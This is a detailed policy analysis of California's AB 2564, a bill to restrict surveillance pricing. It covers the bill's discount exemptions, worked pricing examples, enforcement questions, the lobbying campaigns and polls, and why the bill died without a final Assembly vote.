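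- **Differences in cost.** A retailer could charge people different prices if the difference came solely from the cost of providing the good to them.
- **Bidding and negotiation.** The wording is odd, because it protects differences based solely on "the costs arising from an auction", while bids depend on what buyers will pay. Ward presumably meant to protect the resulting prices.

The ban also left out licensed car dealers that disclose a total price, as the June text had.

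### The discounts retailers could keep

A retailer could use personal information to offer a "customized discounted price", meaning one verifiably below the bona fide market price, in the following situations. The text on GovBuddy gives most of these conditions:

| Who gets the discount | What it must depend on exclusively | Who must get equal terms | Can the retailer combine other personal data? | Must it disclose the terms? |
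|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone canceling a membership or subscription | No rule | No rule | Yes | No |
| A former member or subscriber | Having been one | Everyone the retailer wants back | No | No |
| A past customer | Buying a similar or related good or service | Everyone who recently bought it | No | No |
| Someone who saved an item on the website | Having saved it | Everyone who saved it | No | No |
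| A first-time visitor to the website or app | Its being a first visit | All first-time visitors | No | No |
| Someone who left an item in an online cart | Having left it there | Everyone with the same item in a cart | No | No |
| Loyalty members, broad groups such as students, or people who meet criteria open to anyone | No rule | Everyone who meets the disclosed criteria | Yes | Yes |

For the five kinds of discount that could depend on only one fact, the retailer had to be able to "demonstrate" that it met the conditions. To do so, it would have had to keep records of how its software chose customers.

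The exemption for people who cancel is loose enough that a pet-food subscription service could have used everything it knew about two departing customers to offer one $5 off and the other $20 off, without telling either. Customers who did not try to cancel would have got no discount. The sponsors objected to similar practices elsewhere, though a canceling customer at least knows that the company is trying to keep her.

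The last row of the table matters most for supermarkets. A store could combine any number of facts to decide which loyalty members got a discount, as long as it disclosed the criteria and treated everyone who met them equally.

### Seven cases

Chabria opens her column with a shopper who looks at the same running shoes online for a week and then finds that they cost 20 percent more. If the website raised the price because she kept coming back, the bill would have banned the increase, because browsing history is personal information and none of the bill's discount exemptions cover price increases. The bill would not have applied if the store had raised the price for everyone that week.

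The store could also have produced almost the same result legally by listing the shoes at $120 and taking $20 off for first-time visitors. Everyone would see $100 on the first visit and $120 on the second, without any notice explaining why. The store could no longer single out the keenest shoppers, but Chabria's shopper would be no better off. The main obstacle would have been the "bona fide market price" requirement. If nearly everyone bought the shoes on a first visit for $100, a court might have decided that $120 wasn't a genuine price.

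The bill would have made it illegal for a retailer to run an online test that randomly shows shoppers eggs at five prices, as on Instacart. The discount exemptions would not have covered such a test, because they apply only to prices based on personal information. A grocery website could therefore have given a discount to everyone who had bought bacon, but not to a random half of its visitors, even if nobody paid more than the usual price. It could still have tested prices by changing them for everyone from week to week, but the results would have been less reliable because other things also change between weeks.

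In its March letter to the Assembly privacy committee, Chamber of Progress gave the example of a store that offers a deal on diapers "because you have a baby at home". The bill would have allowed a $3 coupon for everyone who had recently bought diapers at the store, and probably for everyone who had bought baby wipes, since wipes are a related good. The store could not have used a customer's browsing, age and purchases to infer that she had a baby and send her a coupon unless it disclosed those criteria.

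Consumer Reports and TechEquity Action's *Assembly Bill 2564* (2026), the sponsors' letter, cites a 2012 New York Times Magazine article about a Target algorithm that used shopping habits to predict which customers were pregnant. Target then used the predictions to allocate discounts. A score built from many purchases would probably have failed the "exclusively" condition.

In a simpler case, a shopper leaves a pair of shoes in her online cart, and the store emails her a code for 10 percent off. The Connected Commerce Council, a business group, said in its *CA AB 2564 Position Letter re Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that the March text would prohibit such offers. Under the final text, the store could send the code if it sent the same one to everyone with those shoes in their cart, but not if it sent the code only to shoppers its software predicted were unlikely to return.

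The changes of 21 August created a new problem for these codes. The text of 17 August barred a store from combining cart data with other personal information to decide who qualified. The final text also barred this when "offering the discount". Read literally, this wording would have prevented the store from emailing the code, because an email address is personal information. Senate staff noted that Ward did not intend this and that a store could use contact details to send an offer. A court would probably have agreed, but stating this in the bill would have been safer.

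The pasta-sauce coupon example comes from a later Chamber of Progress letter. A small company wants to introduce its sauce to Californians but can afford only a limited number of coupons, so a grocer picks people who regularly buy pasta, try new brands or buy products with similar ingredients. The bill would have allowed a coupon for everyone who had recently bought pasta. It would also have allowed one for loyalty members who had bought pasta three times and tried two new brands in the past two months, if the grocer announced that rule. But the grocer would have struggled to disclose the criteria if a machine learning model weighed dozens of signals and changed its choices every day.

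Stores could mostly still have charged more for distant deliveries, because the bill excluded price differences based on cost. But if software added another $2 because the distant neighborhood was rich, the store would have lost this protection. The bill did not say how to calculate the cost, so a retailer that used rough distance zones might have had to defend them. A separate delivery fee may also count as the price of a service, and the bill didn't cover services.

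The bill covers only goods, so it would not have applied to the Manhattan hotel room that cost more when viewed online from San Francisco, even if the booking site had used a complete profile of the customer.

### Examples from outside the bill

Many of the examples that supporters cited had the same problem as the hotel room, because they involved services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *A.B. 2564* (2026), a June letter to the Senate, listed three groups that surveillance pricing had burdened: Asian customers of a test-preparation company, older users of a dating app and people riding home to nonwhite neighborhoods.

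The sponsors' letter included two examples of people AB 2564 would not have protected. In one, an online casino penalized by a British regulator had advertised free spins to someone who searched for how to unsubscribe from gambling. The other was a hypothetical from Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, in which an airline charges a passenger more because it infers that she is going to a funeral.

The San Francisco Chamber of Commerce correctly pointed out that a proposed city resolution supporting the bill used hotel prices as evidence, even though the bill "would not affect hotel-booking practices". Such examples help to show that companies can use personal data to vary prices, but they don't show what this bill would have changed.

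Another list from EFF does include two retailers, Target and Staples. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that Staples varied the online prices of some items by a shopper's estimated location. Staples seemed to offer discounts to people near a competitor, OfficeMax or Office Depot. According to the sponsors, people in richer areas tended to get more discounts as a result.

Staples is probably the best early example for AB 2564, because it sold ordinary goods and its prices depended on personal information. But the bill might have let Staples keep charging different prices by location, because it allowed retailers to offer discounts to "residents of a specific geographic area" if they disclosed the terms. Staples could have announced which areas qualified and given everyone who lived there the lower price. Shoppers elsewhere would have learned about the difference but still paid the higher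 price.

### Whether to ban only markups

CalChamber objected that the bill restricted price cuts as well as increases, and wanted it to cover only increases. After the bill died, the president of the California Retailers Association similarly told Novak that the Legislature should stop companies from using personal information to charge people unfairly, without making it harder to offer discounts that customers have chosen.

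CalChamber described the text accurately. Assembly staff had written in March that the ban applied whether a personal price was higher or lower. A coalition of supporters wrongly told legislators that the bill "does not restrict businesses from offering lower prices".

Some opponents made worse mistakes. The United Chamber Advocacy Network's campaign page, *Help Oppose AB 2564*, said the bill would prevent discounts for veterans and seniors and special prices for members. The text expressly allowed all of these, with conditions. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who chaired the Senate privacy committee, said the bill "erases the ability of small and medium-sized retailers to offer discounts", according to Consumer Watchdog. Under the bill, a small shop could still have taken 20 percent off everything or given a discount to anyone who joined its mailing list. The actual disagreement was about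 discounts that go only to people chosen by software, for reasons the store doesn't disclose.

Supporters wanted to cover these because, as in the egg example, a store can raise its list price and then send out coupons of different sizes. This can also hurt shoppers the store knows nothing about. Suppose a store sells running shoes for $100 and its software sorts shoppers into keen and doubtful. The store wants $110 from keen shoppers and $90 from doubtful ones. It knows nothing about a third group, who browse privately and don't join its loyalty program. It can charge personal prices in two ways:

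| Shopper | Personal prices around a $100 list price | Coupons from a $120 list price |
|---|---|---|
| Keen | $100 + $10 = $110 | $120 − $10 = $110 |
| Doubtful | $100 − $10 = $90 | $120 − $30 = $90 |
| Unknown | $100 | $120 |

A ban on markups would prohibit the $10 surcharge but allow the coupons. Keen and doubtful shoppers would pay the same either way, while people who had protected their privacy would pay $20 more. Competition limits this tactic, since those shoppers can buy the shoes elsewhere. It works best for a store whose customers have few alternatives or don't compare prices.

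Could the state write a ban on markups that stopped this? The answer depends on which price it uses to measure a markup:

- **The list price.** A prosecutor could easily compare it with what a customer paid. The rule would catch an open surcharge, but not the coupons.
- **A list price that enough people pay.** Suppose the law required at least half of all sales to take place at the list price. If the store sold 100 pairs to keen shoppers, 100 to doubtful ones and 50 to unknown ones, only 20 percent of sales would be at $120, and the store would fail. But it could pass by giving coupons to slightly fewer than half its customers.
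- **The price the store would have charged without personal data.** This is the right comparison in principle. Nobody can observe that price, though, so each side would hire economists to estimate it.
- **The price other customers pay.** This would catch the coupons, but it would also ban every personal discount, because whoever doesn't get one pays more than someone who does.

In July, the San Francisco Chamber of Commerce described a proposed compromise that would amend the bill to prohibit "offering one consumer a higher price than another" while preserving personalized discounts. Taken literally, a law can't do both, because a discount for one consumer means another is offered a higher price. The chamber also said that, as far as its members knew, nobody in their industries charged such higher prices. If so, a ban on markups would cost those members very little but would also do little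 for their customers.

A markup-only rule could therefore work against open surcharges and list prices that almost nobody pays. It would be much weaker against a store that raised its list price moderately and gave coupons to some customers. Senate staff wrote that opponents wanted something closer to Maryland's law, which has this weakness.

AB 2564 mostly avoided the problem by regulating how a store chose who got a discount. A store whose software gave doubtful shoppers $30 off and keen ones $10 off for undisclosed reasons would have broken the law, whatever the list price. A prosecutor would have needed to see the store's rules and code, but not to estimate what the shoes should have cost.

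Every discounted price the bill permitted had to be below the "bona fide market price", which the text didn't define. If other shops sold a pair of shoes for $100, a coupon that brought the price down from $120 to $110 might not have counted as a discount. The bill would also have let a store charge $100 to all loyalty members and $120 to everyone else, so people who avoided tracking could still have paid more.

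### What equal terms would do to discounts

The opponents' better argument is that equal terms can end a discount instead of extending it to everyone. The pharmacy in the earlier example shows how. It sells allergy tablets for $20, and it makes more money by sending a $4 coupon to occasional customers but not to regular ones. With 1,000 customers of each kind and the same invented probabilities, its expected profit would be:

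| Who gets the coupon | Profit from regular customers | Profit from occasional customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $7,200 | $1,600 | $8,800 |
| Occasional customers only | $7,200 | $2,400 | $9,600 |
| Everyone | $3,800 | $2,400 | $6,200 |

If the pharmacy had to treat everyone the same, it would offer no coupon. Occasional customers would lose the $4 discount, and regular customers would still pay $20. This supports Chamber of Progress's warning that some businesses would respond to the bill by offering no personalized promotions.

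Under AB 2564, as under AB 446, the pharmacy could still have offered the coupon to anyone who hadn't bought tablets in 60 days, as long as it announced the rule. Some regular customers would then have waited to qualify, making the coupon less profitable. The bill would have moved some of the benefit from the pharmacy to regular customers who noticed the rule, but the pharmacy might have dropped the offer.

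Senator Catherine Blakespear replied in the Senate that companies had offered sales and coupons for most of modern history without surveillance pricing. That is true of discounts in general, but it doesn't show that stores would replace each targeted coupon with an equally generous public one. White, the economist in Chabria's column, argued that companies were not spending millions on this technology to cut prices and lose money. But a well-targeted discount can raise profit by bringing in extra sales, as the pharmacy's does.

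Chamber of Progress also told the Assembly privacy committee that digital coupons save the average household $1,465 a year. That figure can't be the cost of the ban, because it covers digital coupons in general, including any that every shopper can use, which the bill would still have allowed.

Both sides also had surveys. Chamber of Progress cited one in which 91 percent of more than 10,000 consumers were willing to share personal data in exchange for something of value from a brand. In a January 2025 Consumer Reports survey of 2,209 adults, 73 percent opposed giving newer or less active loyalty members bigger discounts than consistent shoppers. The two results are compatible, because people may be happy to trade their data for a discount and still resent a store that uses that data to give them a smaller discount than other shoppers.

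### Disclosure and small brands

Loyalty program discounts had the heaviest disclosure rules. A store had to "clearly and conspicuously" post the current criteria, the available discounted prices and any conditions. Chamber of Progress objected that retailers combine many changing data points, so thousands of product offers would become "a constantly changing set of public rules".

The size of the burden depends on the kind of program. A store that gives all members the same prices already has to show those prices somewhere. A store that uses a model to choose each member's coupons might have no rule that a person could read. It could try disclosing that the discount goes to members its software rates as less likely to buy. The bill left unclear whether that criterion would be specific enough, and whether equal terms meant the same price for every member. This was probably the most important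 ambiguity in the final text, because much of the personalized discounting at supermarkets like Kroger goes through loyalty programs.

Supporters saw the awkwardness of such a notice as part of its purpose. In KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026), Gordon, a supporter, imagined a store having to tell a shopper that she was getting 5 percent off because it knew she needed diapers, and thought the shopper might go elsewhere. But under the final text, the store would not have had to tell her anything if it based the coupon only on her past diaper purchases and gave it to everyone with the same purchases.

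CalChamber warned that small businesses might lack a website or the staff to keep their disclosures up to date. The August amendments partly addressed this concern. A shop that offered a discount only in its store could put up a sign, and several common discounts no longer needed a notice. It is less clear what a shop without a website should have done if it texted customers coupons for use in the store, because a court might have considered this an online offer.

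The log-in rule helped retailers but made the disclosures less useful to outsiders, because a journalist or a rival would have had to join a loyalty program to see its terms. This would have been a small obstacle if the program was free.

Consumer Watchdog replied to opponents that small businesses rarely use pricing algorithms. That may address the concern about neighborhood stores, but not the concern about small brands like the pasta-sauce company, which relies on a large grocer's data to find customers. Chamber of Progress argued that established brands can pay for broad promotions, while new ones need to focus their spending on the people most likely to buy.

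Suppose the sauce company has $10,000 for coupons. If a model picks 5,000 shoppers and all of them use the coupon, the company can offer $2 each. If the company must include all 50,000 people who recently bought pasta, and they all use the coupon, it can offer only 20 cents. But most people ignore most coupons. If one in ten of the 50,000 used it, the company could afford $2. The broader offer might still reach more bargain hunters and fewer people who would buy the sauce again. So the bill would have made such promotions less efficient, but Chamber of Progress gave no figures for how much.

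The letter also seems to have been out of date in objecting that the bill still banned deals for new customers who hadn't joined a loyalty program. That objection fits the text of 17 August, but four days later Ward allowed discounts for first-time visitors to a website. The letter's objection to keeping each kind of data separate still applied. The Orange County Business Council made the same point about the final text, saying the new exemptions would be hard to use for businesses that rely on several pieces of information to decide who gets a promotion.

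### Enforcement without penalties

The final text had no penalties and gave nobody a right to sue, because Ward had deleted the enforcement section in June. Some descriptions of the bill were never updated, including a GovBuddy summary, marked as verified on 2 September, that listed penalties public prosecutors could recover. The law would still have been enforceable, mainly through the Unfair Competition Law.

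That law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff treat a violation of some other law as unfair competition, even if the other law has no penalties. Prosecutors can ask a court to stop the practice and have long been able to seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a supermarket overcharged regular customers on 1,000 sales of eggs, and a court counted each sale as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 million. That is a fifth of the limit for unintentional violations in the section Ward deleted. Prosecutors already use this law against retailers and technology companies, as in the state's cases against Target and Lyft.

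Courts generally allow claims under California's Unfair Competition Law unless the Legislature has barred them, and AB 2564 did not. In 2013, the California Supreme Court let customers sue Bank of America under that law for breaking a federal disclosure law, even though Congress had repealed the section that let them sue under the federal law itself. A retailer could still have argued that the Legislature removed enforcement from AB 2564 on purpose, and the Assembly staff's summary of the change would have helped that argument.

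The clause that Ward added on 21 August would have made the retailer's argument harder still. It provided that nothing in the bill "limits or impairs any consumer right or remedy" under other laws. It covered only consumers' rights and remedies, while the section he deleted in June had also preserved penalties under other laws. This difference probably wouldn't have mattered much, because prosecutors get their power from the Unfair Competition Law itself. It is therefore very likely that they could have enforced the ban.

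Shoppers would have had a harder time suing. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a consumer can sue only if she lost money or property because of the violation, and she can generally recover only what she lost. A shopper who paid 40 cents too much for eggs on 50 Saturdays could recover $20, if she discovered the overcharge. A class action could combine many such claims. But a customer who paid the ordinary price because software denied her a coupon would have trouble showing that she had lost anything.

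Other laws would have covered some cases. Bonta could still have argued that the CCPA limits unexpected uses of personal information. The state's privacy agency also enforces the CCPA, but AB 2564 would have been a separate part of the Civil Code and gave the agency no new powers. California's civil rights laws could have applied if a store based prices on race or another protected characteristic.

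An older statute, the Unfair Practices Act, prohibits secret rebates and "unearned discounts," but only if they injure a competitor and tend to destroy competition, according to Assembly Judiciary Committee staff. A rival shop might be able to use it against a large chain's hidden coupons, but it would be little help to a customer who had paid more than her neighbor.

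## The August push, the last night of the session and what followed

By August, AB 2564 contained no penalties. It had passed the Assembly in May by a one-vote margin and still needed a Senate vote. On 6 August, CBS News reported that Ward was making a late push to get the bill to the governor. The headline called it a ban on "AI-powered surveillance pricing", but the bill was broader than that, since a store could have violated it using ordinary coupon software.

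Ward needed 21 votes in the Senate and then 41 in the Assembly. In a mid-August column, Chabria wrote that legislators seemed lukewarm and that Ward was lobbying them one at a time. He told her that "millions, if not billions, of dollars in inflated profit" were at stake. That range was a guess, since nobody had published a measurement of what retailers earn from personalized prices in California.

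White, the economist in the column, worried about inequality. He argued that the owners of large retailers, who are mostly rich, would collect the extra profit while everyone else paid more. The extra profit is plausible, because personalized prices raised the seller's profit in the ZipRecruiter experiment. But more than 60 percent of the customers in that experiment benefited, so it is less certain that everyone else would pay more.

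### The campaigns

In *California's clashes over business regulation rage on as legislative session nears end*, Walters (2026) used AB 2564 as an example of the Capitol's most enduring conflict, between business on one side and unions, personal injury lawyers, consumer advocates and environmentalists on the other. The column appeared on 21 August, the day of the bill's last amendments, when both sides were applying "maximum pressure". Both campaigned on the cost of living. Supporters said the bill would stop stores from overcharging people, and retailers said it would take away coupons.

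The opposition had grown since June, when 19 groups were registered against the bill. Digital Democracy, CalMatters' bill-tracking website, lists about 50 opponents, not counting duplicates. More than half are local chambers of commerce, from Beverly Hills to Colusa County. Two opponents, the San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce and the Gaslamp Quarter Association, are from Ward's city.

Local chambers can be more useful to a campaign than another statewide association, because each can tell its own legislator that businesses in the district are worried. For example, Assemblymember Al Muratsuchi, who represents the coast southwest of Los Angeles, voted for the bill in May. The chambers of commerce in Torrance, Redondo Beach and Manhattan Beach, all in his area, opposed it. He never had to vote on the bill again, so it is unknown whether they changed his mind.

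About as many organizations were listed in support, including unions of nurses, teachers and school employees, along with privacy groups and advocates for the poor. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of trial lawyers, had backed the bill since March, when it still let consumers sue for a court order. Most environmental groups took no position.

Small-business groups were also divided. The CAMEO Network, which works with very small firms, supported the bill, as did the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for independent shops against large chains. Two associations of family-owned businesses opposed it.

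It is not clear how much either side spent. Chabria wrote that lobbyists for big retailers and data brokers were spending against the bill, but gave no amount. California requires organizations that lobby to report their total spending and the bills they worked on, but generally not how much they spent on each bill. A large total from CalChamber would be weak evidence of heavy spending on AB 2564, since the group lobbies on many bills at once.

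### The polls

Each side had surveys that seemed to show the public agreed with it:

| Used by | Poll | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Data for Progress and Groundwork Collaborative | American voters | 72% would accept smaller average discounts if everyone was offered the same price |
| Supporters | GBAO Strategies, distributed by the grocery workers' union | Americans | 68% worried that surveillance pricing would raise grocery costs, and 5% thought companies used it to lower costs |
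| Supporters | Consumer Reports, January 2025 | 2,209 adults | 73% opposed giving newer or less active loyalty members bigger discounts |
| Opponents | A 2024 survey cited by Chamber of Progress | More than 10,000 consumers | 91% would share personal data in exchange for something of value |

The GBAO poll measures what people fear and believe, so it is poor evidence of what stores do. Novak, who reported the results, gives neither the sample size nor the question wording. The term "surveillance pricing" may have skewed the answers. A poll about "personalized discounts" would probably have found less worry.

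Chamber of Progress also told the Assembly that 70 percent of consumers value loyalty programs, and that about 24 percent of those earning under $40,000 rely on them when choosing where to shop. The bill allowed loyalty programs, so the 70 percent figure doesn't show that people opposed it. Judging by the 24 percent figure, roughly three-quarters of low-income shoppers don't rely on loyalty programs to choose a store.

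None of these polls tested the rule legislators were arguing about. A better question would have asked Californians whether a store should be allowed to send a coupon only to customers chosen by its software, without explaining how the software chooses them. The Data for Progress question comes closest to this.

Even a large majority in a poll may not change many votes in a legislature, because people can dislike surveillance pricing without ever calling their Assemblymember about it. Grocers cared much more about AB 2564, which was their industry's highest priority of the year, according to the California Grocers Association's *Grocery Industry Notches Win on Surveillance Pricing* (2026).

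### The Senate debate and vote

The bill was ready for a Senate vote on 24 August, three days after its last amendments, but the Senate took it up only on 31 August. The official log contains no reason for the wait. Authors often hold a bill until they think they have the votes, and the result suggests that Ward had few to spare. The delay hurt the bill because it left the Assembly less than a day to act instead of a week.

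Since Ward sits in the Assembly, a senator had to present the bill for him. LegiScan lists that senator as Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat who had voted for the bill in the Senate privacy committee in June.

Senator Catherine Blakespear, also a Democrat, spoke in favor. She asked her colleagues to imagine a new father searching online for a baby thermometer late at night, and a retailer using that information to charge him as much as possible. AB 2564 would have banned charging the father a higher price, but not showing him the most expensive thermometers first, which is what happens in the FTC staff's version of the example.

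Blakespear said that the opposition was mainly about discounts, and the debate supports her account. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, the chair of the privacy committee, said he supported regulating surveillance pricing but objected to the bill's effect on smaller retailers' discounts. He had not voted when his committee passed the bill in June. Consumer Watchdog complained that many Democrats and Republicans repeated the same concern.

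The Senate passed the bill by 22 votes to 14, with four senators absent. It needed 21 votes. The Senate has ten Republicans, so at least four Democrats voted no. The split among Senate Democrats was a bad sign for the bill in the Assembly, where 17 Democrats had already declined to vote for it in May.

### Why the Assembly did not vote

The bill went back to the Assembly the same day. The midnight deadline passed, and the last entry in the official log is still "Concurrence in Senate amendments pending."

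The reason is not publicly known. Perhaps the Assembly ran out of time, Ward lacked the votes, or the leaders decided not to call the bill up. More than one of these could be true, since leaders with little time left have a reason to skip a bill that might fail.

The California State Assembly's summary of the day makes lack of time look insufficient on its own. Apart from budget bills, the Senate passed 31 Assembly bills on 31 August. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes to 28 of them that same day. Two of the 28 had received fewer votes in the Senate than AB 2564 did:

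| Bill | Subject | Senate vote on 31 August | Assembly action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1156 | Solar projects on protected farmland | 21–14 | Accepted the changes |
| AB 2575 | AI in health care | 21–10 | Accepted the changes |
| AB 2564 | Surveillance pricing | 22–14 | No vote |
| AB 1560 | Certification of lobbyists | 39–0 | No vote |

For 11 of the 28 bills, including both in the table, the Assembly first suspended one of its procedural rules. It could presumably have done the same for AB 2564.

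However, the summary does not give the hour of each vote. If the Senate finished with AB 2564 shortly before midnight, a shortage of time may have mattered more than it appears from these numbers. The remaining bill without a recorded Assembly vote was AB 1903, on construction defects. It had passed the Senate 40 to 0, though it may not have needed a further vote.

No senator opposed AB 1560, but it still got no vote in the Assembly. Something other than controversy must have stopped it, so a bill left pending was not necessarily short of votes.

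There are better reasons to suspect a shortage of votes in Ward's case. Without new supporters, he could lose only one of the 42 members who backed the bill in May and still have enough votes. Since then, about 30 more groups had come out against the bill. The August amendments might have won over some members who did not vote in May, but the main business groups still opposed the bill.

Legislators torn between unions and local businesses also stood to gain from avoiding a vote, because a no would have angered the unions and a yes would have angered the chambers of commerce. The Assembly did let one bill fail openly that night by refusing to accept the Senate's changes to a measure on mobile home rents in Torrance.

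Reporting on other bills shows that Assembly leaders were willing to stop measures on the last day. The majority leader, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, blocked SB 1013, a Senate bill on license plate cameras, before it could reach the floor, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). The article describes SB 1013 as one of a handful of bills that looked ready to pass but "died under mysterious circumstances". It does not name AB 2564, whose 22-vote majority in the Senate did not make its passage certain.

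A wildfire liability bill also never came to an Assembly vote that day, Sumagaysay (2026) reported in *Wildfire liability bill dies without a vote on final day of session*. Newsom and the utilities opposed that bill. A governor's opposition gives leaders of his own party an obvious reason to hold a bill back, but Newsom had taken no reported position on AB 2564.

There is also no direct evidence that the leaders disliked Ward's bill. The May roll call shows that Aguiar-Curry and the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, both voted for it. They could have changed their minds, or they could have still supported the bill but decided not to force reluctant colleagues to vote on it.

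Consumer Watchdog wrote that the Assembly "declined to take up" the vote, which suggests a deliberate decision, but the group did not say who made it. The most likely explanation, inferred from the vote counts, is that Ward did not have 41 dependable votes and leaders preferred to use the remaining hours on bills that had enough support.

On the day of the missed vote, the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes to AB 1331, a workplace surveillance bill, so the missed vote doesn't show that it opposed limits on data or AI in general. Newsom later signed two other measures on surveillance and automated decisions at work, according to Alajaji. Unions supported those protections too, but none of them affected grocery coupons.

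### Reports that the bill had passed

Some people were wrongly told that California had banned surveillance pricing. KALW, a San Francisco public radio station, ran the headline "California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing" and said the bill was going to Newsom, who had until the end of September to sign or veto it.

The mistake is easy to make because both houses had passed a bill with that number, but the texts differed. Novak cites KALW as the source for its claim that the bill missed its deadline, but KALW reported the opposite.

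Bill-tracking websites can also mislead. Digital Democracy's page still lists the bill as "In Progress" because the last official action left it pending, but it could have stayed pending only until the session ended.

### Reactions

The California Grocers Association told its members they had won. Delaying the bill until the session ended had the same effect as defeating it in an Assembly vote.

The California Retailers Association was more conciliatory. Its president, Rachel Michelin, called the bill "overly broad" but told Novak that the Legislature "can and should" deal with companies that use personal information to charge people unfairly high prices. She hoped the two sides could begin next year with "areas where there is genuine agreement rather than starting over".

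Consumer Watchdog blamed the Assembly for believing "small business fear mongering". Justin Kloczko, the group's privacy advocate, also complained about the quality of the data. He had asked large data brokers for their files on him and received hundreds of pages of guesses about things like his net worth and favorite brands. Experian had scored him "below average" as an impulse shopper. A broker had his race, income and brand preferences wrong.

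His files resemble the mistaken profile that Consumer Reports found at Kroger. They show that companies sell unreliable guesses about shoppers, but not that any store used the guesses about Kloczko to set a price. Bad data may also lead a store to overcharge a shopper it wrongly thinks is rich, or to send a better coupon to one it wrongly thinks is a bargain hunter.

Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of the bill's sponsors, told KALW for its article on the bill's passage that surveillance pricing seemed "particularly harmful" for groceries, clothes and household needs. That partly supports the bill's limit to goods. She also said that most companies were using some form of the practice, naming Instacart, Staples and Office Depot among others. No one had shown that most companies were using it, and the FTC had written less than two weeks earlier that the extent of the practice was not well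 understood.

Ward publicly explained in 2025 why he was holding back AB 446, but neither Novak nor Consumer Watchdog quotes him on why its successor, AB 2564, failed. Sabrina Cervantes, the senator behind the license plate bill, told CalMatters after her bill failed that she would continue the fight next year.

### The new session

By 5 December 2026 there was no sign that Ward or anyone else had announced a replacement for AB 2564, though legislators cannot introduce bills for the new session until the next Legislature convenes on 7 December. A new bill would then normally wait about a month before its first hearing, as AB 2564 did in February and March.

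If the Assembly had accepted the Senate's changes and Newsom had signed the bill, the ban would probably have taken effect on 1 January 2027. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. So the missed vote delays any California ban by at least a year, unless legislators pass an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

Newsom will not decide on the next bill, because his term ends in early January 2027. Democrat Xavier Becerra and Republican Steve Hilton were running to succeed him, and Becerra led in virtually every poll when Novak wrote in September. Coverage of AB 2564 did not include either candidate's view of it. A governor's position could matter well before a bill reaches his desk, because legislators are less willing to take a difficult vote on a bill they expect him to veto.

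The vote counts on AB 2564 are also a poor guide to how the Legislature will vote in 2027. Every Assembly seat and half the Senate seats were on the ballot in November 2026, so some of the legislators who voted on the bill will be gone.

They will have more time, however, because a bill that stalls in 2027 can resume in 2028.

Michelin's offer gives them a starting point, but it leaves open what a store may do with customers' data after they join a loyalty program.

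Michelin wants to protect "a legitimate discount that a consumer has chosen to receive". The shopper who comes every Saturday may have chosen to join her supermarket's program, but she did not choose to get a smaller egg coupon because software predicted she would come back anyway. A ban on unfair price increases would probably still allow the smaller coupon.

Ward faced a similar choice in 2025, when he refused to go ahead with a bill that covered only price increases at large grocery stores. The retailers' offer could be better than that bill if it covered every kind of store, but it could also be worse, because Michelin did not mention penalties, which the 2025 bill included.

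If supporters put the penalties back, the bill will probably have to go through the appropriations committees in both houses again, and the Senate's committee is the one that narrowed AB 446. If they leave the penalties out, they will again have to rely on other laws to enforce the ban.

Two bills might get around the deadlock. The first could ban personal surcharges, with penalties, and test whether the retailers really support that idea. The second could deal with personal discounts. The risk for Ward is that legislators would pass the first, tell voters they had banned surveillance pricing, and lose interest in the second.
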